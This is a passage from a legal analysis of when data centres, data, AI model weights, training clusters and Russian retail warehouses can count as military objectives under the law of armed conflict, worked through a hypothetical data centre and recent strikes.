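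Under either view, a network of buildings does not become one target just because a workload moves between them. The sister site is a separate object that does no military work in normal times. The attacker would need good evidence that the army was going to use it before treating it as a military objective. It is not enough that software could send the work there, since by that standard every data centre in a provider's network would qualify.

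France's position would let the brigade name the service itself as the target. According to the text reproduced in *Military objectives*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, the data, processes or flows that make up a service may be a military objective, as may the equipment. An attacker could then aim at the service wherever it was running. This is useful for a cyber operation, which can follow software from server to server, but a missile still has to hit a building, and that building must itself be a military objective.

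### Shell, servers and data

Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, of the United States Military Academy, begin from the contents of a data centre. In Articles of War's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) they write that a data centre "is not a singular object" and divide it into three elements, each of which needs its own assessment:

- **The shell and its support systems.** Walls, cooling equipment and backup power units are seldom military by nature, unless they form an integral part of a military installation. They are seldom military by location either, except on a site such as a base. Their status usually depends on the work that they make possible.
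- **Servers and network equipment.** These qualify if they store or process military intelligence, for instance, or supply computing power for identifying targets. They may also qualify because of what the enemy intends to do with them, and Alcala and Nasu accept ownership or a contract for military use as possible evidence of that intention.
- **Data and applications.** A program that sorts drone video plainly helps the army, but whether the program can itself be a target depends on whether data is an object at all.

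The division shows where a building's military character comes from. The roof over Hall 3 contributes to military action only because the servers under it do. If the army ended its lease and moved out for good, the roof, the cooling and the servers would become civilian again together.

Dividing a data centre into three elements does not mean that an attacker may always treat them as three targets. Alcala and Nasu use the components to decide whether "a center itself" is a military objective, which is compatible with the whole-building view. The division matters more when the equipment is housed separately. Under the study group's test, generators in a separate structure outside are a separate object, and if they power military servers, they may qualify as a military objective because of that use. Destroying them might stop the army's work without burning the hospitals' servers, but it would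 also cut off the hospitals' power.

### Whether data is an object

The rules on military objectives and civilian objects apply to data only if data is an "object", and the treaty leaves that open. The first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013 by a group of experts chaired by Schmitt, gave the answer that has dominated the debate since. Most of the group thought that data is not an object, based on the word's ordinary meaning and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". On this view, computers and networks could be military objectives, but the information on them could not. An operation that deletes or alters files would generally not be an attack unless it also caused injury or physical damage, for example by disabling a control system so badly that its components had to be replaced.

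A minority of the experts objected that an enemy could then erase valuable civilian records without breaking the rules on attacks. The majority replied that this was an argument about what the law ought to be.

Mačák (2015), in *Military Objectives 2.0*, defends the minority view on the ground that data, like a bridge, can be altered and destroyed. He also criticises the majority's method. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The experts cited the convention but did not explain what the ordinary meaning of "object" was or discuss the other methods of interpretation. Mačák also does not accept that a reading must have state practice behind it before it can count as existing law. International law has no legislature, and arguments about what its rules are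 have always included some argument about what they should be.

Mačák's criticism of the method is persuasive. The 1987 commentary dates from a time when hospitals and governments kept most of their records on paper, so it is a weak basis for excluding digital records. His reading would protect civilian data as an object, but it would also allow attacks on data that qualifies as a military objective. He accepts this, and gives weapons logs and military logistics data as possible examples. He counts both stored content and working code as objects, while Heather Harrison Dinniss, who otherwise largely agrees with him, would count only the code.

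States have been slow to take sides. By the end of 2025, 36 had published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace, but Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 that had expressed a view on data as an object:

| Position | Number of states | States identified by name |
|---|---|---|
| Data is not an object | 2 | Denmark, Israel |
| Data is or can be an object | 7 | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France, Germany |
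| The question needs further study | 2 | None |

The states split seven to two, but 11 states are far too few to establish a customary rule in either direction. Israel is the only state at war in 2026 that is named. The two sides are also a little closer than they look from the count, because Denmark and Israel accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it would foreseeably harm people or physical objects. On the other side, Costa Rica is unusually specific and says that states must protect medical, banking, social security, tax and corporate data.

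Some data, such as the data hospitals rely on, is protected whether or not the law treats data as an object. Zhou reports wide recognition that the special rules for certain objects and activities also cover the data they rely on. For other civilian data, she warns of a "significant protection gap" if the rules on objects do not apply. A consultation among states that she helps run published a first draft on these questions in April 2026 and aims to finish by the end of the year.

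The dispute matters most for operations that leave the hardware intact. Suppose an attacker uses malicious software to erase the files on all 40,000 servers in the invented data centre, but the machines still work. If data is an object, the army's video files are a military objective, the banks' accounts are civilian objects, and wiping both without distinction is an indiscriminate attack. If data is not an object, and only physical harm makes an operation an attack, erasing the accounts falls outside most of these rules. The attacker would still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Erasing the hospitals' records would be different, because it could foreseeably injure patients.

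In a drone or missile attack, the dispute over whether data is an object has less effect on the choice of target, since the building and its servers are objects on any view. It mainly affects whether lost civilian data counts as incidental harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker might target military data by destroying the building that holds it. This would add little to the attacker's rights. A building that stores data for current military operations may already be a lawful target because of that use. If it were not, the data inside would not make the building a lawful target in its own right, and the attacker would have to count the building's destruction as harm to a civilian object.

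### Model weights and copies

An AI model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are data, so their status depends on the same dispute. If the army's program in Hall 3 runs on such a model, Denmark and Israel would regard the servers, but not the weights, as a possible military objective. France and Germany would regard the weights in use as a possible military objective too, so on their view an attacker could delete or corrupt them and leave the hospitals' machines alone.

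Treating weights as an object raises the problem of the unit again, because the test of one building or structure does not work for a file. The object could be the model as a whole, including every copy, or only the copy the army is running. The second answer fits Article 52 much better, because an attacker has to assess each object individually and deleting one copy does nothing to the others. A company may keep the weights of a popular model in dozens of data centres, where shops and schools use them. If the object were the model as a whole, the army's use of one copy would expose all the others to attack, and the attacker would again be treating a whole network as the target.

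Copies outside the army's own system therefore need their own evidence. A backup that the army keeps ready at the sister site may have a military purpose, but an identical file on a university's server does not have one just because the contents match. Each copy of ordinary records, such as the government data that Ukraine keeps on servers in allied countries, also has its own status, as does each building that holds one. Alcala and Nasu observe that an army can carry on from another copy when satellite images are stored in several places. Whenever an army can do this with its data, destroying a server that otherwise qualifies as a military objective may not bring the definite military advantage that Article 52 requires.

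## Does it contribute to military action

Once the attacker has identified the target building or machine, it has to decide whether that object makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, use or purpose. Any one of the four is enough. Military action includes more than combat. In his July 2026 primer in Just Security, Michael Schmitt counts the logistics and supplies that enable an army to fight, but not contributions to political or economic ends.

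Experts disagree about how close the link to the fighting must be. The US Department of Defense's manual says that the contribution need not be "direct" or "proximate", while the International Law Association's study group requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare requires a contribution that is "actual and discernible". Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes quotes all three and describes the threshold as relatively low. A server that picks out targets for drones meets all three standards. The choice of standard matters more for objects several steps away from the fighting, such as a laboratory, a taxpaying company or a cluster of chips training a model that an army may later use.

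### Nature and location

If an object is military by nature, such as a tank or an air defence radar, the attacker only has to identify it correctly, and nobody needs to show how it was being used at the time. The status is also permanent, unlike a status based on use or purpose.

Civilian infrastructure therefore rarely counts as a military objective by nature. The Harvard manual suggests that oil installations and main transport routes do, but the study group and Schmitt disagree. If a refinery were military by nature, an attacker could bomb it without evidence that any of its fuel had reached an army. The same would apply to data centres if lawyers put them in this category because modern armies need computing.

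The data centres most likely to count as contributing to military action are the self-contained modular units that Amazon supplies to the US Department of Defense for places with little infrastructure. An attacker would still have a stronger legal case with evidence of military use, since a similar unit could presumably serve a mine or a relief agency.

An object contributes by its location when the site itself matters to military operations. The evidence comes from maps and what is known of the enemy's movements. The usual example is a bridge whose destruction would stop supplies from reaching enemy troops. A data centre could qualify if, say, its building controlled the only road through a valley, regardless of what its servers were doing. Closeness to the front is only a clue to how an object is used.

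### Use, and why a small share can be enough

Classifying an object as a military objective by its use requires evidence of what it is doing at the time of the attack. That evidence is hard to get because outsiders can seldom see what a site is computing. Private ownership makes no difference. As Buzatu (2026) notes in *Bombing Clouds*, a company's site can become a military objective if it supports military use.

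The share of an object in civilian use doesn't affect whether the object contributes to military action, because the test is what it contributes, not how much of it is used for that purpose. If a small military tenancy never counted, an army could protect its command systems by placing them in a data centre with enough civilian customers. Equally, a building used entirely by a defence ministry contributes nothing to military action if it holds only the pension records of civilian staff.

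The word "effective" sets the lower limit. A soldier who checks his private email has used a server, but it would be absurd to say that the server had contributed to military action. Between that soldier and a targeting system there is a range of cases:

| What the data centre does or has | Does it make an effective contribution? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It stores staff records of civilian officials who have no military role | No | The army uses the records to run its forces |
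| It stores intelligence | Yes, by use | The intelligence no longer has any military value |
| It runs targeting software | Yes, by use | The army moves the software elsewhere for good |
| It once trained a model that the army now uses | No | It is still training that model, or is going to |
| Its owner holds a defence contract | Not on that fact alone | The contract commits this building to military work |
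| It has powerful chips that the army could requisition | Disputed | Evidence shows that the army intends to take them |

The staff records example comes from the Amazon analysis, which imagines a data centre holding personnel files on park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps is part of the army, but the rangers have nothing to do with the army's military capabilities. Soldiers' records are harder to judge. A register for calling up reservists helps the army put people in the field. A payroll system is less directly connected to military action, so the difference between the American wording and the study group's could decide the case.

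Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone conversations on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until the company cut off its access in 2025. While the servers held intercepts that the unit was using for operations, they probably met the first condition. Whether anyone could lawfully have attacked a building in a country outside the war is a separate question. Once the unit had lost access and moved its files, Microsoft's past dealings with it could no longer meet that condition.

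### Purpose: contracts and capability

The purpose criterion exists so that an attacker does not have to wait for troops to move into a barracks before treating it as military. But the attacker has to infer the enemy's intentions, and Schmitt warns that if a mere possibility of military use were enough, the number of lawful targets would be "astronomical". In his primer, the attacker needs information reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military ends. Worst-case assumptions and the possibility of converting the object are not enough.

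Alcala and Nasu, writing in the same month, read purpose more broadly. In their view, a data centre may qualify before any armed force has used it. They accept the special capability of its machines as evidence, as well as ownership or a contract for military use.

The March Amazon analysis, which Schmitt wrote with Klaudia Klonowska, appears to contradict them on contracts, because it requires that the object itself serve the military or be almost certain to do so. This is stricter than the "reasonable commander" standard in Schmitt's primer, though the two may differ little in practice. The disagreement narrows, however, when one considers the contract's terms.

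Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle hold the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, but it does not commit all of their data centres to military work. According to The Intercept, Google says the Pentagon uses both its general public cloud and smaller isolated networks. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Department of Defense alone and serves them from data centres in Des Moines, Iowa, and northern Virginia. An enemy that could identify those data centres would have much stronger evidence of military use than it has for an ordinary Microsoft site.

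Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer quoted by The Intercept, says a data centre supporting the JWCC is targetable. This is plausible if the centre is reserved for the armed forces and does more than routine administration. The claim would be too broad if "supporting" included every site where a contractor might place some Pentagon work.

Alcala and Nasu refer to a contract for the military use of the equipment. If such a contract names the building and the army is due to move in next week, a reasonable commander could conclude that the army will use the building, and Klonowska and Schmitt would have little reason to object. A general supply agreement does not support that conclusion. Cases in between are difficult, such as when a contract reserves capacity in a named building but the army may never use it.

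Alcala and Nasu disagree with Schmitt much more sharply about capability. They write that servers with "the specific capabilities to serve a military interest" could qualify, and that an attacker may regard exceptionally powerful computers as an alternative source of computing power for battlefield simulations. Schmitt's test excludes this, because a machine's capability shows only what the enemy could do with it, not what the enemy has decided to do.

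The example given is El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, which the United States uses at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to run simulations for its nuclear stockpile. El Capitan shows how valuable a supercomputer can be to a state's forces. But it belongs to a nuclear weapons programme that already uses it, so it doesn't show that an equally fast machine at a weather service would be a military objective.

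Their longer study of the purpose criterion also finds that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure, including oil refineries, as military because of its design or potential. This helps their case for refineries, since an army at war needs fuel every day and will very likely take some from any refinery within reach. The inference is much weaker for a particular cluster of chips, because an army needs only a small part of a country's computing power and can get it from many places.

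The one good argument for a broader test is that a cloud provider can hand servers to an army in minutes, whereas a factory that switches from tractors to tanks needs months and gives warning. An attacker that must wait for firm evidence of intent may get it only after the military work has begun. But the same reasoning applies to every general-purpose server in the country. Attackers also don't lose their chance by waiting, because the servers qualify as military objectives by use once the work starts.

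Alcala and Nasu limit their argument by saying that nobody should presume a data centre to be targetable, and that attacking powerful machines may not offer the definite military advantage required when the enemy has alternatives. They leave the decision to the commander's "good faith assessment". This is looser than Schmitt's test, because a commander can be sincere and still have no reasonable basis for the conclusion.

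### Satellites, 3D printers and AI training clusters

Many commercial satellites contribute to military action through their current use, so there is no need to argue about their purpose. Companies such as Planet Labs and BlackSky sell images that armed forces use for reconnaissance, and communications satellites run by SpaceX and Viasat connect deployed troops. A satellite doing this work contributes even if it also serves farmers and shipping companies.

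The dispute begins with satellites that have never been used for military purposes. A spacecraft built to remove debris might also be able to damage a working satellite. Alcala and Nasu argue that it may be a military objective if its design or characteristics enable it, in the circumstances at the time, to contribute to the enemy's military action. But this looks more like an argument about the spacecraft's nature than its purpose, because purpose depends on what the enemy intends to do with it. The stricter reading requires some sign that the enemy plans to use it militarily, such as an order placing it under military command. Alcala and Nasu advise caution about applying targeting rules in orbit at all, because states developed those rules for war on Earth. They think the case for applying them is strongest when an attack would foreseeably cause harm on the ground.

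The same 3D printer can make phone cases and drone frames. Ukraine has dispersed its arms production among many small sites, some of which use 3D printers, so that no single Russian strike can do much damage to it. Alcala and Nasu argue that the printers' flexibility and the growing military reliance on printing are good grounds for classing them as "dual-purpose" objects, which may qualify as military objectives without demonstrated military use.

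Three hypothetical workshops in the same town own the same model of printer. The first is printing drone frames for a brigade, so it contributes by use. The second has accepted an order for frames and will start on Monday, which is good evidence of purpose. The third makes artificial limbs and has no dealings with the army. On Schmitt's reading, the third workshop is plainly civilian. Alcala and Nasu would require an assessment that its printer was making an effective contribution in the circumstances, but it is hard to see what that assessment could rest on except the printer's capability and the habits of other workshops. In this case, their broader reading comes close to letting an attacker judge a whole category of machine, although the law requires a judgment on each object.

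AI training clusters are harder to judge because training may take place long before any military use. The Intercept gives the example of an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude, the American company Anthropic's language model. US forces reportedly used Claude to speed up air strikes on Iran. When asked whether this made the site equivalent to a bomb factory, Kalpouzos said it depends on what the site is doing when the bomb hits. The site could be a lawful target if it is then training the model that the armed forces use in operations, for instance to classify objects better.

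Kalpouzos also mentions training that improves "user-interaction features", which seems too generous to the attacker. Companies update popular models constantly, so on this view any cluster that made a model slightly more pleasant to use would be contributing to military action, even if an army were only one customer among millions. Training a model to recognise armoured vehicles has a real link to the fighting, but general improvements that reach soldiers along with everyone else would probably not meet the study group's requirement of a proximate nexus.

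A cluster training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for a company with no military customer makes no military contribution by use. Showing a contribution by purpose would require evidence about this cluster or this model, such as a government order to hand the model to the army when training ends. A minister's speech about winning the AI race would not be enough. Nor would a law allowing the state to requisition computers, just as Britain's power to requisition merchant ships in 1982 did not make its whole merchant fleet a target. On Schmitt's reading, the cluster remains civilian.

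On the broader reading, such a cluster might not be protected, because it has the "exceptionally high processing power" that Alcala and Nasu describe. Their exception for computers with many alternatives gives it little protection, since few other machines could replace it. The most advanced civilian laboratories would then be among the easiest to classify as military, even if they had done nothing for an army. This matters in practice because Ukraine's October strikes hit the sites that housed Yandex's AI supercomputers, and no published evidence ties those machines to the Russian armed forces.

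### The Wildberries warehouses

Ukraine's campaign against the online retailer Wildberries raises the same questions, but here the goods are visible. It began with strikes on two warehouses, at Elektrostal and Kotovsk, on the night of 17 to 18 July 2026. By late August drones had hit more than twenty of the company's warehouses, according to the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan in the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), and the deaths he lists total 15. Associated Press' *A Wildberries depot in Russia is hit again and destroyed* (2026) reported that dozens of facilities had been hit and that a second strike had destroyed the Kotovsk depot.

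President Zelensky's first explanation was that the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. In legal terms this is a claim about use, and it could be enough to show that the warehouses contributed to military action. Schmitt explains that a warehouse contributes if it regularly passes drone parts to the armed forces. Storing electronics that might go into a drone is not enough if the army has neither bought them nor been promised them.

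The best public evidence comes from Meduza's *Ukraine says online retail giant Wildberries helps supply Russia’s military* (2026). Its reporters searched 77 pro-war channels and online communities for appeals to buy particular Wildberries products for soldiers. They found 1,882 separate listings between July 2022 and July 2026, worth about 18.6 million rubles, or roughly $240,000. Medical supplies were the largest category, and only 23 listings were for drone components. Meduza found no information that Russia's Defence Ministry used the company systematically.

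These figures certainly understate the total, since many volunteers never say where they shop and a single listing may represent hundreds of tourniquets. But Wildberries reportedly has about 200 major warehouses and logistics sites, so the listings average about nine per site over four years.

Some of the goods did reach particular units. In March 2026 volunteers in Sevastopol asked people to send supplies for Russia's 205th Brigade to a Wildberries pickup point there. The list included a soldering iron, a surge protector, shade netting and thermal underwear. The pickup point may have held goods for a unit at the front for a few days, so there was a real military use, but it is hard to call the contribution effective.

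Wildberries marketed goods to military buyers. Until the strikes began, its website had a section called "Everything for the SVO", the Russian abbreviation for the war, which offered radios, body armour and drone components. This undermines founder Tatyana Kim's claim that the company sold only goods that could also be found on Amazon or Alibaba. However, it does not show which goods were in which warehouse.

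In *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?*, Tsybulska defends the strikes and cites a Ukrainian drone commander, Yurii Fedorenko, who said that Russian forces began rationing cameras, propellers and batteries afterwards. If he is right, the company mattered more to Russia's drone units than Meduza's count suggests. But his statement comes from one side in the war and describes the combined effect of many strikes, so it cannot show how any one warehouse was used before it was hit.

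Khachatryan thinks Ukraine confuses a marketplace with a supply centre. He writes that Ukraine has not alleged that the Russian state procures equipment through Wildberries warehouses, only that the marketplace lists items with military uses. He accepts that if inspections or intelligence had confirmed military supplies at many of the sites, a commander could treat that as some evidence about another, but with some 200 sites the pattern would have to be very strong.

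A lawyer quoted anonymously in Meduza's *A legitimate target or a war crime?* also considered the warehouses unlikely to qualify. But the article overstates the rule when it says a warehouse cannot be attacked if weapons make up a negligible share of its stock. A few crates of missiles could make an effective contribution to military action even if they filled only a corner of a very large building. The attacker would consider the civilian goods and workers around them later, when weighing the expected harm.

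The public evidence does not show that any particular warehouse contributed effectively to Russia's military action. Ukraine may have unpublished intelligence, and the answer could differ between warehouses. The same test applies to Russian attacks on Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian delivery company that, according to Meduza, had counted over 400 hits on its premises before 2026. Tsybulska's argument that the Wildberries strikes were symmetrical concerns retaliation and is not evidence of what was inside the buildings.

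The comparison with data centres is fairly close. A retailer that sells drone batteries to anyone is much like a provider that rents powerful chips to anyone who pays. A crate addressed to a brigade is like a block of servers that an army has reserved for use from Monday. In both trades the supplier may not know what a customer intends, but that ignorance does not affect whether the building is a lawful target.

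### Objects that finance the war

Ukraine later put less emphasis on drone parts when explaining the strikes. Zelensky called the campaign "long-range sanctions", and Chatham House's *Will Ukraine’s Wildberries attacks force Putin to the negotiating table?* (2026) describes it as an effort to make the war too costly for Russian business. In August Ukraine began to strike Ozon, a rival marketplace, which put its losses by the third quarter at 30.1 billion rubles, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Ozon logistics center in southern Russia* (2026). Military supply could explain the choice of Ozon, because Meduza had found more orders for drone components there than at Wildberries, but economic pressure would explain it equally well.

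The United States holds that economic value can sometimes make an object a military objective, though this has long been disputed. Its Department of Defense manual extends "military action" to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", so an oil terminal may be a lawful target because exports pay for the war, even if the enemy's army uses none of the oil. A serious argument supports this view, since weapons cost money and a state that depends on oil exports might recover more easily from losing a depot than from losing its main terminal. The manual adds that an object need not provide immediate battlefield gains or contribute to a specific operation.

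Schmitt reports that most states and commentators reject the American view, and he agrees with them. Almost every productive business in a country at war pays taxes, so the argument has no obvious limit. The effect also depends on markets, national budgets and decisions about what to buy. The manual's reply addresses the objection that the benefit may come late, but not that it may never reach the armed forces.

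Tsybulska's account unintentionally shows how long the chain from a strike to its effect on the war can be. The strikes hurt Wildberries and its sellers, Kim asks the government for help, a state-owned bank may take part in a rescue, and less money is then left for the war. Each step is believable, but the government could also refuse to help, borrow more or cut other spending. Khachatryan notes that Ukraine has never argued for the American interpretation, but says Ukraine has applied it in practice. His conclusion fits the later statements better than Zelensky's first one, which, if true of the warehouse in question, would have justified a strike under any interpretation.

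If revenue alone were enough, a data centre that sold chatbot subscriptions to foreign customers could be as open to attack as one that sorted drone video for an army, provided that the income helped to pay for the war. The American view need not go quite that far. The manual's examples are power stations and facilities that refine or distribute oil, and an AI company that pays little tax is not much like an oil terminal in a state that depends on oil. The closest parallel would be a data centre in a country whose government relied on exports of computing.

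Even then, the attacker would have to show a contribution to the current war. Harm to a country's AI ambitions, which analysts saw in the strikes on Yandex, is even further from the fighting than harm to its present revenue. The United States also has a particular reason to be careful, because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and an enemy could use the same interpretation against them that the United States uses against the enemy's industries.

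### The invented data centre

In the invented data centre, the army's servers in Hall 3 make an effective contribution to military action through their use if the drone video comes from current operations and the results go to units in the field. On the majority view, the whole building then meets the first condition, even though the army's share of it is small.

A copy of the lease would not prove this by itself. The army might be using the servers to sort footage of floods for a civilian rescue service. The attacker needs evidence of the work, such as intercepted messages in which units receive the results. Small changes to the facts give different answers:

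- **The army has signed the lease but moves in next week.** If the lease names Hall 3 and technicians are already installing the army's software, there is good evidence of purpose on either reading.
- **The army has no lease, but the chips in Hall 3 are ideal for analysing video.** The building is civilian on Schmitt's reading. On Alcala and Nasu's it could qualify if the chips were unusual enough, which ordinary rented servers are not.
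- **The army has moved the analysis out and left only the leave records of its civilian cooks.** The building no longer contributes to military action, unless the army plans to bring the analysis back.
- **The army was never there, but the banks in Hall 1 lend money to the government.** Only some version of the war-sustaining view could make the building a target.

The sister site is the hardest part of the example because it does military work only if Hall 3 fails. If the army has reserved capacity there and rehearsed the move, it plainly intends to use the site if it loses Hall 3. A commander planning to destroy Hall 3 could therefore reasonably conclude that the sister site will soon do military work, although a commander with no such plan could not.

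## Does destroying it bring a military advantage

Even if the army's servers in Hall 3 contribute to military action, the building is a lawful target only if destroying it would also bring a definite military advantage. An ammunition depot easily meets this second condition of Article 52. The condition matters more for a data centre, because cloud providers design their systems so that losing one building disrupts service as little as possible. In their Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, Klonowska and Schmitt consider the condition particularly significant because the threshold for an effective contribution to military action is so low.

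### What "definite" and "military" exclude

The US Department of Defense's manual describes a definite advantage as "concrete and perceptible" and not "merely hypothetical or speculative". The ICRC's commentary on the treaty rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages", and says that those who order an attack must have enough information to judge this. "Definite" therefore describes how real the gain is, not its size or timing. The manual says the advantage need not be immediate, so an attacker may destroy a factory whose shells would not have reached the front for two months.

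Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites probably failed this test. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States used the centres for military work. If so, Iran would have had little confidence that the strikes would weaken either country's forces. Even if the strikes did stop some military work, that would not justify a decision based on a guess.

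Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives before it attacks. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to reveal what the data centres did for the enemy. Such information is useful to an army, but seeking it does not help justify the strikes, because the attacker has to make that distinction beforehand.

An advantage is "military" if it hinders the enemy's operations or improves the attacker's own. *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (Gaudreau, 2003) reports that Australia and New Zealand have declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. Stopping the army in Hall 3 from analysing its drone video is a military gain because the army then finds fewer targets and the attacker's soldiers are safer. Schmitt's primer in Just Security excludes gains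 that are merely political, economic, financial or psychological. A fall in a cloud company's share price or a week of public anger over failed card payments would not count.

### How a building becomes civilian again

A warehouse or data centre that the army has stopped using for good is civilian again, because bombing it would give the attacker no military advantage. But an army that switches off its servers for a weekend of maintenance has not given up the building, so the attacker can still reasonably expect military use.

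Canada, Italy and the Netherlands declared something similar about cultural objects when they joined Additional Protocol I. In their view, a monument that an army uses loses its special protection only while that use lasts. Gaudreau prefers this wording to declarations without a time limit, because an object the enemy occupied temporarily is not a military objective once the enemy has withdrawn.

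This matters for repeated strikes on the same data centre. Even if Yandex's AI supercomputers had been doing military work, an attacker would need a new justification to strike their halls after the company had moved the computers out. The attacker would have to know of other military work in the building or a plan to bring some back.

### Copies and spare capacity

Redundancy means keeping more copies or machines than the work needs, and failover means switching to the spares when something breaks. Lawyers disagree about how redundancy affects the military advantage of destroying one site.

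UNIDIR's *Clouds of war*, from April 2026, holds that the assessment of advantage "must be independent of the existence of redundancy measures". It gives no reasons, but there is a fair case for this view. An army with two supply bridges can send its lorries over the second if the first is destroyed, but few people would call the first a civilian object for that reason. If a spare always cancelled the advantage, an army could protect anything it used by keeping a second one. Attackers also seldom know what backups the enemy has.

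The difficulty is that Article 52 ties the advantage to "the circumstances ruling at the time", and a working backup is one of those circumstances. An attacker who knows that the enemy will lose nothing, but ignores it, is not assessing the situation it faces. The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because losing a bridge reduces the number of lorries that can cross in a day, while an army loses nothing when one copy of a file is deleted if it can read another.

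Klonowska and Schmitt give redundancy a smaller role. They write in Just Security that striking one data centre still brings a definite but limited advantage when the data survives in others. In their view, the limit matters later, when the attacker weighs the advantage against the expected civilian harm. This fits the meaning of "definite", since a small gain can still be real, for example if engineers need a week to restore the data from a copy or analysts have to work over a slower connection.

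However, they do not show that some gain always remains. Suppose the army's system switches to an identical copy within seconds and nobody in the field notices. The attacker has left the army with one fewer backup, which would help only if it later destroyed the other copies. Unless it plans to do so, the advantage looks much more like the "potential" kind that the ICRC's commentary excludes.

Alcala and Nasu go further in Articles of War, arguing that an attack may bring no advantage at all if copies of the same images exist elsewhere or there are alternatives to a specialised computer. Of the three positions, theirs is the closest to the words of the treaty, and it works well for stored files. It works less well for computing, because a spare site has a limited number of machines and the work it takes over may have to wait or displace other work.

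This position also seems to have an awkward consequence. An army could keep copies of its targeting data in five buildings and use whichever was convenient. An attacker that considered each building alone would find no advantage in destroying any of them, so the whole system would be immune from attack.

Gaudreau lists ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that read "military advantage" as the advantage from "the attack considered as a whole", not from isolated parts of it. An attacker with a realistic plan to destroy all five copies in one operation could therefore count the advantage of destroying all five, though each building would still have to contribute to military action itself. An attacker that could reach only one building could not count the advantage of destroying all five.

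Spare capacity can also run out quickly, as Yandex and Amazon found when the strikes disabled more sites than the companies had planned for. If either company had been running military work, one of its buildings might have been almost worthless as a target on one day and valuable three days later. An attacker must therefore consider the capacity the enemy has left rather than the capacity it advertised before the war.

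On balance, redundancy should count, but it will usually reduce the military advantage without eliminating it. The advantage disappears only if the military service would continue almost undisturbed and the strike is not part of a larger attack that would stop the service. UNIDIR's position is sound as a warning that a nominal backup does not prove that an army will lose nothing, but it goes too far if it requires attackers to ignore what they know.

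### Hours lost in the invented data centre

If the invented army has no sister site, destroying Hall 3 stops its video analysis for the 720 hours (30 days) it takes to rebuild. With the sister site, all the analysis stops for 6 hours and half of it stops for the other 714. The sister site therefore cuts the loss by almost half, to the equivalent of 363 full hours (6 + 714 ÷ 2).

The table adds two versions with a better sister site, because the three positions differ most when little or nothing is lost.

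| What the sister site can do | Analysis lost | UNIDIR | Just Security | Articles of War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no sister site | 720 hours | Definite advantage | Definite advantage | Definite advantage |
| Take half the work after six hours | 363 hours | Same as without a sister site | Definite but smaller | Probably definite, because half the work has nowhere to go |
| Take all the work after six hours | 6 hours | Same as without a sister site | Definite but probably minimal | Doubtful |
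| Take all the work at once | None | Same as without a sister site | Still definite on their general statement | Probably none |

In this example, all three positions would probably give the same answer on the building's status, but they differ over how much the attacker has gained. If an attacker also used UNIDIR's approach when later weighing the advantage against civilian harm, it could claim about twice the advantage it expected. *Clouds of war* does not discuss this use.

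The number of hours lost is only a rough measure of the advantage, since some hours matter far more than others. If the attacker's troops are crossing a river that night, the first six hours may matter more than all the rest, and the attack would still bring an advantage even if a sister site could then take over all the work. In a quiet month, an army at half capacity would analyse its most urgent video first, so it would lose less than half the value of the analysis.

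The 30 days may also be the wrong period, because the army doesn't need its servers to be in this particular building. If it could rent enough capacity elsewhere after ten days, the loss would be 6 hours plus half of the remaining 234 hours, or 123 hours. It is much more likely to find that capacity if it needs ordinary cloud servers than if it needs scarce chips.

The attacker might instead plan to destroy both sites in one operation, which would bring the loss back to 720 hours if both took equally long to rebuild. As the previous section explained, that plan could itself give the attacker reason to expect military work at the sister site. It would also endanger the civilian tenants of a second building.

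### Pressure to end the war

Attacks on things that civilians need can push a government towards a ceasefire, and attackers sometimes treat that pressure as a military advantage. The main legal authority for treating it this way is a remark about a power station by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission in *Eritrea’s Claims 1, 3, 5, 9–13, 14, 21, 25 & 26* (2005). The commission decided claims for compensation from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000.

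On 28 May 2000, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on the Hirgigo power station, about ten kilometres from the Eritrean port of Massawa. The plant was almost finished and still in testing. Eritrea argued that its army had its own generators and that its Defence Ministry used no more than 4% of the country's non-military power supply.

A majority of the commission nevertheless held that the plant was a military objective. Massawa had a naval base, its old power station was failing, and Eritrea intended the new one to replace it. The majority concluded that destroying a large plant meant to supply such a base would offer a distinct military advantage.

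The majority did not need to go further, but it also treated the plant's economic importance as evidence of a definite advantage, because Ethiopia was trying to force Eritrea to end the war. It wrote that there are "few military advantages more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict". It did not require proof that the bombing had influenced Eritrea's decision to accept a ceasefire three weeks later.

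This view makes some sense, because states fight to change an enemy's decisions, and a war that ends sooner kills fewer people. Schmitt objects in Just Security that counting this kind of coercion effectively removes the word "military" from the test. It would also favour the attacks that hurt civilians most. In the invented data centre example, shutting down four hospitals and the banks might put more pressure on the government than stopping the army's video analysis.

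The majority's reasoning is also circular. It said that economic losses are a lawful means of gaining an advantage when they result from "attacks against military objectives", but it was supposed to be deciding whether the power station was a military objective. And it judged the advantage against the armed conflict as a whole, which is much broader than the single attack in the ten states' declarations, because almost any loss might weaken a government's will over an entire war.

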